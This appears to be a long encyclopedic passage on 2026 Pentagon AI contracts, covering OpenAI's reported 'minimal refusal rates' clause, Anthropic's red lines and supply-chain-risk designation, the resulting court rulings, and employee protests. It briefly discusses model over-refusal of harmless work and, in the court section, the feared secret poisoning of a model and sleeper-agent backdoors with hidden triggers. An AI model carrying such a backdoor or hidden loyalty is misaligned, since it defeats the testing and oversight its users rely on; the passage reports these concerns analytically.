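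Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, concluded that engineers were working with the Pentagon to build systems "for surveillance, targeting, and killing". Her suspicion is reasonable because the contracts mention intelligence and warfighting, but their published wording does not prove it. Goodfriend also argued that agreements on "autonomous systems" cast doubt on Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises about autonomous weapons. The phrase could refer to weapons, unarmed vehicles or software agents.

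OpenAI's February amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. None of the released papers on Google or xAI has a section with that name. The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks, so the released papers don't establish that they accepted weaker oversight. OpenAI told the outlet that its signed agreement forbids mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

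Another provision required the companies to help the Pentagon anticipate dangers from their future models. People worried about losing control of AI had spent years trying to get defence officials to listen to such warnings, so to them this looks like an achievement. Khlaaf saw a conflict of interest. She told The Intercept that the companies had little evidence for their forecasts and favoured risks that suited them, including an AI arms race and "speculative 'existential' risks". She wanted independent assessors to do the work.

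Khlaaf is right about the conflict of interest, whatever one thinks of existential risk. A company should not be the only judge of whether the model it sells is safe. But the company's staff usually see a new ability or fault before anyone else, so the Pentagon would be unwise to do without their warnings. The Pentagon also needs independent testers, which makes the cuts to its testing office harder to defend.

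### "Minimal refusal rates"

The most disputed passage concerns how often OpenAI's models should refuse requests. Companies train models to refuse some requests, and the public version of ChatGPT, for example, would not help The Intercept rank enemy fighters for drone strikes. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that a version of OpenAI's contract labelled P00003 required the company to deliver, among other things, tests and refinements of "OpenAI Mission Models". The contract defined these as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates".

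The outlet had reason to think this was the final text. It had asked the Pentagon only for signed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A separate document showed that OpenAI and the government had agreed to an expanded version P00003 on 6 February 2026. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon then confirmed that the disputed text was the signed version.

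Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. Within days the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and promised the correct one, without giving a date. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had proposed the phrase, OpenAI had rejected it, and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase did not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI.

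These denials differ slightly. OpenAI said it had never agreed to the phrase, whereas the Pentagon's statement would be true even if an earlier signed version had contained it. The contract of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out the text beneath it. OpenAI's account may well be true, since it is specific and publication of the signed February documents could easily disprove it. Both accounts support the claim that the Pentagon asked for a model that seldom refused.

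It is less clear what the Pentagon wanted such a model to do, because the document does not list the requests it should accept. Khlaaf thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". But the Pentagon may have had a more innocent reason to want fewer refusals, since a public chatbot might refuse to discuss nerve agents with an analyst who is trying to protect soldiers from them.

Refusals matter more when a contract contains few other limits. On 9 February, three days after the signatures on version P00003, OpenAI announced that it would provide ChatGPT through GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. Albergotti (2026) reports in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that the company accepted a clause allowing "all lawful uses". But it supplied the ordinary ChatGPT, with its usual safeguards, so the model could still refuse requests the contract allowed.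 Google and xAI had accepted the same clause and removed some of their models' restrictions. If OpenAI supplied a model with minimal refusals under such a clause, there would be few limits on its use other than the law.

In 2002 Yudkowsky expected a military project to alter a Friendly AI that refused to fight. The Pentagon's request resembles what he feared, though nothing in the documents suggests that officials saw refusals as moral judgements. A commander could reasonably see them as a product fault, especially if the model also refuses harmless work. It is difficult for a supplier to remove mistaken refusals without also removing those that would stop a crime, and a low overall refusal rate does not show whether the supplier has succeeded.

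OpenAI had spent months considering whether its employees would accept the GenAI.mil arrangement, according to Albergotti. Some employees favoured it because they did not want to give an advantage to Grok, xAI's model. They were applying the race argument to another American company, while earlier versions had mostly concerned China or careless military laboratories.

### OpenAI's rules on targeting in 2026

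OpenAI continued to change its public rules after it signed the prototype agreement. The October version of OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025) prohibited automating high-stakes national-security decisions "without human review". In July 2026 the company published principles for security work, which David Kris, a former senior Justice Department official, had helped to draft. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the principles also apply to its existing work for the Pentagon.

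The principles clearly allow the logistics tool and most intelligence analysis, although OpenAI says it will not support mass domestic surveillance. They are more permissive on target selection than the 2024 policy appeared to be. Uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", but need closer scrutiny when software takes over much of the process. The company declined to distinguish between offence and defence, arguing that the same operation can be either, depending on its purpose and context. Its executives had used that distinction to reassure staff about Anduril nineteen months earlier.

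OpenAI's main argument for the change is that elected governments, not a small group of private companies, should decide how a country uses force, and that democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves and to learn how to govern it. This is a serious argument, but it does not oblige the company to take part, any more than a democratic vote for a war obliges every engineer to work on weapons. OpenAI partly accepts this, since it reserves the right to refuse uses that conflict with its principles.

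The principles require "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase close to the one in Directive 3000.09. This standard "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", but people must make informed decisions in advance about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other limits on a system's use. A drone that chose its own targets within such limits might satisfy the principles, although it would count as autonomous under the directive. OpenAI says its current Pentagon contract forbids using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but a later contract could drop that restriction without breaking the principles.

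## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2024 to 2026

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and in July 2025 the company signed the same kind of prototype agreement as OpenAI. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a developer that gave more weight to safety. They believed that powerful AI was coming whether or not they built it, so it was better for careful developers to be among the leaders. Anthropic justified working with the military by applying this race argument to countries as well as companies.

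### How Claude reached classified networks

Anthropic first relaxed its rules for governments in June 2024. Its *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced "contractual exceptions" to its usage policy for selected agencies. These exceptions allowed legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, for instance to find human traffickers or to warn of an attack early enough for diplomacy. The bans on weapons design, malicious hacking and spreading disinformation stayed in place. Anthropic hoped that AI would help elected governments serve their citizens and "promote peace and security".

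In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software, on a network cleared for secret information. Palantir already had the contracts and the connections to military data, so Anthropic could reach classified users without setting up its own. The arrangement also put Palantir between Anthropic and the people using its model.

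The partnership grew quickly, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models made for national-security customers. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. By January 2026 the usage policy for Pentagon work permitted offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

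Amodei gave his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote of "the existential importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies". He had made a similar argument in 2024, when he proposed an "entente" of democracies. He said that Anthropic had been the first frontier lab to put models on the government's classified networks, where they helped with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He also said that the company had given up several hundred million dollars of revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

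Anthropic had little power to enforce the two remaining prohibitions. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic also cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. If an official had used Claude to sift through millions of Americans' records, the company would probably have learned of it from a leak. The prohibitions depended on the Pentagon's willingness to keep the contract, so the contract's wording mattered a great deal.

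### From the Venezuela raid to the ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions, which became known as its red lines. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording by email from 4 December until 4 March.

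During these talks, on 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. Claude's role is not publicly known and might have been anything from translating documents to helping plan the raid.

Michael later complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation, probably this one. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the legality of the operation or something else. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use, and nobody has produced evidence that the company tried to stop it. A supplier has ordinary reasons to ask how a customer is using an unpredictable product, but an officer who hears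 the question during a war may wonder what the supplier would do if it disliked the answer.

On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the Pentagon to put the "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. The relevant part of his memorandum was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Six days later Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of Anthropic's proposed limits. He wrote that the limits were based on the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

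Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that can bar a company's products from defence work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions.

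Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. President Trump responded the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on his social network and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" in a post. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence.

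### Anthropic's case

Amodei defended the two red lines on different grounds. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with the technology. American agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, and until recently no agency had enough analysts to combine them for the whole population. AI can automatically combine them into a comprehensive picture of any person's life. A promise to obey the law therefore offers little protection, because much of what Amodei feared is probably lawful. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

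He argued that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" to choose and attack targets on their own, and that nobody had yet built proper guardrails. He also wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and that the partly autonomous ones in use in Ukraine were vital. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon did not accept.

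Anthropic knew its models' faults well, so its warning about reliability deserved weight. The Pentagon does test each model before using it, but under an "any lawful use" clause the main limit on autonomous weapons would be Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite. A weakness in Amodei's position is that his public statement set no standard of reliability. Someone would have to decide when Claude was reliable enough, and a customer could reasonably fear that the supplier would keep postponing that decision.

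Neither argument is an objection to war. Amodei told CBS News that Anthropic accepted about 98 or 99% of military uses, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines. The Pentagon said no*. The Google employees who wrote in 2018 that their company should not be in the business of war would have rejected most of what Anthropic sold. Anthropic's position was also less strict than the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, since Amodei was willing to help develop a machine that could reliably decide whom to kill.

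### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument was that elected representatives, not a private company, should decide what the government may do. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can restrict the purchase of Americans' data, but neither can remove the head of a private company. If elected representatives have left a practice legal, a supplier that forbids the government to engage in it is substituting its own judgement for theirs. Hegseth called this an attempt to "seize veto power" over military operations. That overstates what Anthropic did, but the principle is sound. Citizens who welcome a company's refusal to let a government they distrust do something may regret the precedent when another company does the same to a government they elected.

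Limits on "mass" surveillance or "fully" autonomous weapons were also hard to apply in practice, because they have to be interpreted, sometimes in a hurry. An agency might want to search 50,000 Americans' travel records for three suspected spies, or a ship's defences might have to respond to a swarm of drones in seconds. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross a red line. Anthropic's offer of exceptions made its rule more flexible, but no commander would want an operation to depend on reaching an executive by phone.

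The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports, which would mean Anthropic was risking an important military tool over uses that nobody had planned. If so, the two exceptions would have barely restricted the Pentagon in practice, and a statement of present intentions does not bind later officials. The better reason for refusing the exceptions was the precedent. A department with thousands of suppliers can't easily run a war under thousands of different codes of ethics, and if it accepted two exceptions from one company, others would ask for their own.

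Sharon Swingle, a government lawyer, later warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). But Anthropic had been dropping restrictions for nearly two years, which is evidence against her warning.

These arguments justify the Pentagon in refusing Anthropic's terms and buying from someone else. Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do that. The two sides went to court over whether a company that declines to sell on the Pentagon's terms should lose its other customers, and these arguments don't show that it should.

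### The designation

Michael signed a four-page memorandum on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post. He wrote that Anthropic could disable its model or change its behaviour in the middle of a war, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He said the risk had grown during the contract talks, when Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

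Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The government normally applies the label to companies suspected of ties to hostile states (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Anthropic said the government had never before applied it to an American company. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei assured customers that the letter covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Hegseth's post, which he had not withdrawn, was much broader. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company estimated that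 the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

Hegseth had used two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. One is section 3252 of the military code, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect national-security computer systems. The other is section 4713 of the public-contracts code, part of a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. On 9 March Anthropic sued in San Francisco over Hegseth's use of section 3252 and the orders of 27 February. The same day, it asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review his use of section 4713.

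### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended the orders and the section 3252 designation but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude (Lin, 2026). After both sides had submitted their evidence, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim and called the measures "illegal and baseless".

Lin decided first that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a public matter, that the punishment would deter an ordinary speaker, and that its speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech. It argued that it would have assessed the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused the clause silently. Lin answered that the Pentagon had worked with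 these restrictions for two years, praised the product and recorded no supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

Anthropic's refusal and its publicity came in the same few days, so the government's own words are better evidence on this question than timing. Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael's memorandum listed its behaviour in the press among the reasons for the designation.

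Lin also found that the Pentagon had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no warning and no chance to reply. She thought a reply would have mattered because Michael had misunderstood the technology. The government did not contest Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access a deployed model. Its lawyers instead cited the risk that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version to reflect its own "moral and policy judgments".

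People who study AI safety would take that danger seriously. Anthropic's own researchers showed in 2024 that a model can behave well until a hidden trigger appears, and that standard safety training may not remove the behaviour. Davidson and colleagues at Forethought had warned armies about hidden loyalties for similar reasons. But the Pentagon offered no evidence that its tests would miss such a flaw, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other opaque models. The same fear would apply to every supplier, including those that accepted the clause. Lin noticed that this also made the ultimatum pointless, since a company that planned to sabotage its model could have signed the clause and done so anyway.

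Her third group of findings concerned section 3252. The statute covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that Congress was concerned with hidden attacks, and that a supplier who argues openly about a contract is not an adversary. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, provided it instead. The letters to Congress did not discuss milder measures, although the law requires them to.

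She concluded that the stated reason was a pretext. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential, and Michael had kept negotiating after he called the company an unacceptable threat. From April, officials had also discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. Amodei and Lin saw the threat to compel Anthropic as a contradiction. It is not quite one, because a government can want a product while distrusting its maker. But an official who feared sabotage would be unlikely to plan to force an unwilling company to keep supplying the software.

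Anthropic lost one important claim. Lin thought the company had not shown that the president lacked the power to order agencies to stop using its products. She blocked agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliation, so a president who gave the same order for ordinary commercial reasons might succeed.

### The appeals court's contrary decision

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it declined to suspend the section 4713 designation, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage military technology during an active conflict.

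At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas asked Anthropic's lawyer to forget the "crazy rhetoric" and the worry about a kill switch. "They still have this concern, right? The model is unpredictable," he said. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed and called the designation a "spectacular" overreach, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports.

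Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao ruled against Anthropic on 25 September, with Henderson dissenting. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a risk the 2018 law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They also held that the secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology, and that he had broken neither the statute nor the Constitution. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes Henderson's dissent as depending on whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk; she evidently thought it did not.

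The courts disagreed partly because the statutes are worded differently. Section 3252 refers to an adversary, while the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product. The Pentagon therefore did not have to show in the Washington case that Anthropic was an enemy. The Washington judges also did not have to defend the president's order or Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, the most extreme of the measures Lin considered.

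The courts' disagreement about the Constitution does not come from the statutes. Both courts considered much the same conduct by the same officials, but Lin found retaliation and the majority did not. The majority's strongest argument is that judges are badly placed to decide how much uncertainty about a model an army should tolerate in wartime. But all the leading models are unpredictable, so unpredictability cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic's. The difference was that officials had lost trust in Anthropic, partly because of what the company said in public.

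The two decisions left the measures of February and March in this state:

| Measure | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| President's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's products | San Francisco | Lin barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on any business between military contractors and Anthropic | San Francisco | Unlawful; the government conceded it had no statutory basis |
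| Designation under section 3252 | San Francisco | Unlawful |
| Designation under section 4713 | Washington | Upheld, so the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

Civilian agencies could therefore buy Claude again, and an aircraft maker could use it for payroll but not on a Pentagon contract that the designation covered. The decisions did not restore the red lines. Even if Anthropic had won completely, the Pentagon could still have chosen a supplier that accepted its clause.

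On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also said he had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely, pointing to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The request was still pending when his article appeared on 20 November.

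Former service secretaries, retired officers, 149 former judges, civil-liberties groups and Catholic moral theologians supported Anthropic in briefs to the court. The Clearinghouse's record of the case lists one brief for the government, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute. Many of Anthropic's supporters were defending a supplier's right to refuse a contract without being punished, a position compatible with thinking that Anthropic should have accepted the clause.

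### The phase-out of Claude

Removing Claude took longer than the February orders implied. Civilian agencies could block a website, and several did so within hours, but the Pentagon had Claude inside other companies' software, and some contractors had used it to build products they had already delivered. Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. This was a sensible way to avoid disruption, but it was odd to rely on a company suspected of sabotage.

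The 180 days ended in early September. By then the injunction had suspended one designation but left the other, under section 4713, in force. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* (5 September), Michael wrote on X that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk for the Pentagon and the defence industry. His statement was consistent with Lin's ruling nine days earlier, because she had no authority over the section 4713 designation.

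In October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude, but outsiders have good reasons to doubt that the break was complete. Anthropic can't confirm the claim because it cannot see how the military uses its models, and much of the software involved is on secret networks. Contractors had built Claude into their products to varying degrees, and the Pentagon may not know of every case. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using Mythos, another Anthropic model, in April, a month after the designation. Officials could truthfully say they had removed Claude from their main systems even if Mythos remained in use for cyber defence.

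Congress might change the rules for future disputes. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an account of the July hearing, mentions language in a defence bill that would forbid designating an American company for declining contract terms. The ban would need to cover both statutes, since Hegseth lost under one and won under the other. It would protect a company's other business, but the company would still lose the Pentagon as a customer and any say in how the military uses AI.

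## Other labs' classified deals in 2026 and the response to them

On 27 February 2026, a few hours after Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would supply its models to the Pentagon's classified networks. He said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Anthropic and the Pentagon had failed to agree on both points. OpenAI accepted weaker contract wording but kept more technical control over its models than Anthropic had.

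### How OpenAI planned to enforce its limits

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as those made by a "social credit" system. OpenAI said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

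OpenAI relied on four safeguards. The first was existing law, which restricts spying on Americans. The second was the contract, which refers to that law and which OpenAI could end if the Pentagon broke its terms. Third, the models would run only in the cloud, where OpenAI would operate its own safety software, including classifiers to detect forbidden uses. Fourth, OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would work with the government.

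The safety software was a real advantage because it might let OpenAI detect a breach itself, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. But The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not explained how its experts could oversee an organisation with over two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff. According to CNBC, Altman told employees that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the technology.

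### OpenAI's wording and Anthropic's demands

OpenAI published only extracts from its contract. They differ from the limits that Anthropic described in public:

| Subject | What Anthropic wanted | OpenAI's wording in February | Change on 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most military uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | None |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where the law allows it | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, "as consistent with" existing legal authorities | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
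| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons until the models are reliable enough | No independent direction of weapons where law or Pentagon policy "requires human control" | None |
| Other automated decisions | No separate red line | No high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for a human | None |

Anthropic wanted its two exceptions to apply whatever the law said, while OpenAI's February clauses mostly restated the law. OpenAI's weapons clause, for example, refers to cases in which Pentagon policy "requires human control". Pentagon policy may rarely require human control in the sense most readers would expect, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a human to approve each attack.

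OpenAI replied that the question didn't matter in practice because its models would run in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon needs a model running on the weapon itself. This argument is persuasive for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less so for software in a data centre that picks targets and sends them to drones. Some specialists already count such software as an autonomous weapon.

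The company also said the contract fixed the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood in February, so later changes to them would not loosen the contract's limits. In the published extracts, though, only the directive carries a date, and the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" in general. Whether the contract fixed the rules became important in June, when the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

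Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers of the blog, gives a simpler reason for suspicion. Hegseth had just refused to concede these points to Anthropic, so observers doubted that he had conceded them to OpenAI. This evidence is only circumstantial, because officials distrusted Anthropic by then and might have accepted terms from another company that they would not accept from Anthropic. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* reached a similar conclusion from the deal's text, finding no meaningful restriction on spying on Americans or building fully autonomous weapons. It added that no contract was likely to prevent misuse, and that Congress would have to set rules for every supplier.

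### The revision of 2 March

The February wording did not mention the data on Americans that agencies may lawfully buy from brokers. Amodei had refused the "any lawful use" clause partly because it would allow the use of such data. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, also raised this gap in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026).

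Within three days OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed to add two sentences to their deal. The first bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Under the second, the Pentagon understands this restriction to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI said the Pentagon had also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. Altman conceded that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026), but said he had been trying to calm the dispute.

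Critics concentrated on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". In 2013 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the NSA did "not wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans, and months later Edward Snowden's leaks showed that it did so routinely. Agencies call it "incidental" collection when they gather Americans' messages while spying on foreigners, and they consider it legal. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that the Pentagon might not regard compiling dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases as "surveillance" at all. (Anthropic partly funds a political group that Carson co-founded.)

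Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, added to the confusion. She wrote that the Pentagon had no legal authority to acquire or analyse commercial data at scale, but a declassified report from 2022 describes it acquiring such data. She also promised a fuller explanation of the contract, but later told a questioner that she was not obliged to share its language. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, said that only releasing the contract could settle the matter.

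Still, the revision was a substantial improvement. An official who used purchased location records to build profiles of Americans could not easily claim that the tracking was accidental. But the revision left a large exception for incidental collection, and the public still had to trust that the NSA was excluded.

### Boaz Barak's qualified defence

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, gave his personal view of the deal in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, published on Windows on Theory. He would have preferred OpenAI to work on science, health care and education before anything related to weapons or spying. But he thought the deal gave the industry a chance to treat mass surveillance as a catastrophic risk, to be measured and reported like the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons.

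Barak argued that authoritarian governments have always needed large, obedient bureaucracies. In East Germany, about one percent of the population served as informants, in addition to the full-time secret police. AI could replace such people with agents that never leak information or refuse illegal orders. He imagined a tax authority staffed by AI, whose leaders order audits of their political enemies. Even a well-behaved system might not detect the political purpose, because it has information only about its own task, while a human official can also read the news. Forethought's 2025 warning about AI-enabled coups is similar, but Barak's example requires neither soldiers nor any great advance in AI.

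He thought people were focusing too much on the contract's wording and too little on its enforcement. Mass surveillance needs many operations, so safeguards could prevent it even if they missed some of them. He welcomed the weapons clause but thought it was a small concession, because anyone was unlikely to use a large cloud-based model to steer a drone. He was more worried that OpenAI's models might eventually help people select targets, and wanted very extensive testing first.

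Barak's point about scale is good, but his tax example undermines it. If an AI auditor cannot tell that someone chose its case for political reasons, a classifier examining the same request may not be able to either. OpenAI would need to look for patterns across thousands of requests, on networks designed to keep information from outsiders. Barak acknowledged that secrecy makes abuse harder to detect and said it was too soon to "declare victory".

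### Google's terms and the May agreements

The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reports that Google agreed in late April to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The contract is not public, but PYMNTS quotes some of its wording, obtained by The Information, in which both parties agree that the Pentagon "should not" use the system for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control".

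Google's clause covers "target selection", which OpenAI's published clauses do not mention, but it is otherwise weaker. "Should not" reads more like advice than a prohibition, and "appropriate" is as vague as it is in Directive 3000.09. The contract gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it has full discretion over its own settings, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

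On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the start-up Reflection. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that it added Oracle a few hours later. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says the companies will deploy their technology for "lawful operational use" in combat, intelligence and administration, and mentions no other limits. The Pentagon said it wanted to avoid depending on one supplier, a reasonable aim after its trouble with Claude.

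Senator Elizabeth Warren suspected another purpose, citing a report in a letter to Hegseth that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give up its limits (Warren, 2026). She asked for the full contracts, whether all eight companies had the same terms, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them wording that it had refused Anthropic. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model. Her questions suggest that Congress still knew little about the deals two months after they were announced.

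### Objections to particular uses

Most early protest inside the companies opposed surveillance and autonomous weapons rather than military work in general. An open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and "autonomously killing people without human oversight". It began with about 175 signers from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatures, almost 400 from Google, and Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March.

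Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, tried to put pressure on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner explains that he expected Google to tolerate losing a hundred ordinary engineers but not Dean. About 250 employees signed Turner's petition asking Dean to insist on Anthropic's red lines.

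Turner also wrote 25 pages of model contract terms and oversight rules, which would have allowed uses such as missile defence and forbidden targeting without human control. A review body would have advised on contracts, and management could have overruled it but would have had to disclose this to staff in a yearly report. Demis Hassabis referred the proposal to two senior policy staff. According to Turner, they had not evaluated it when Google signed its deal.

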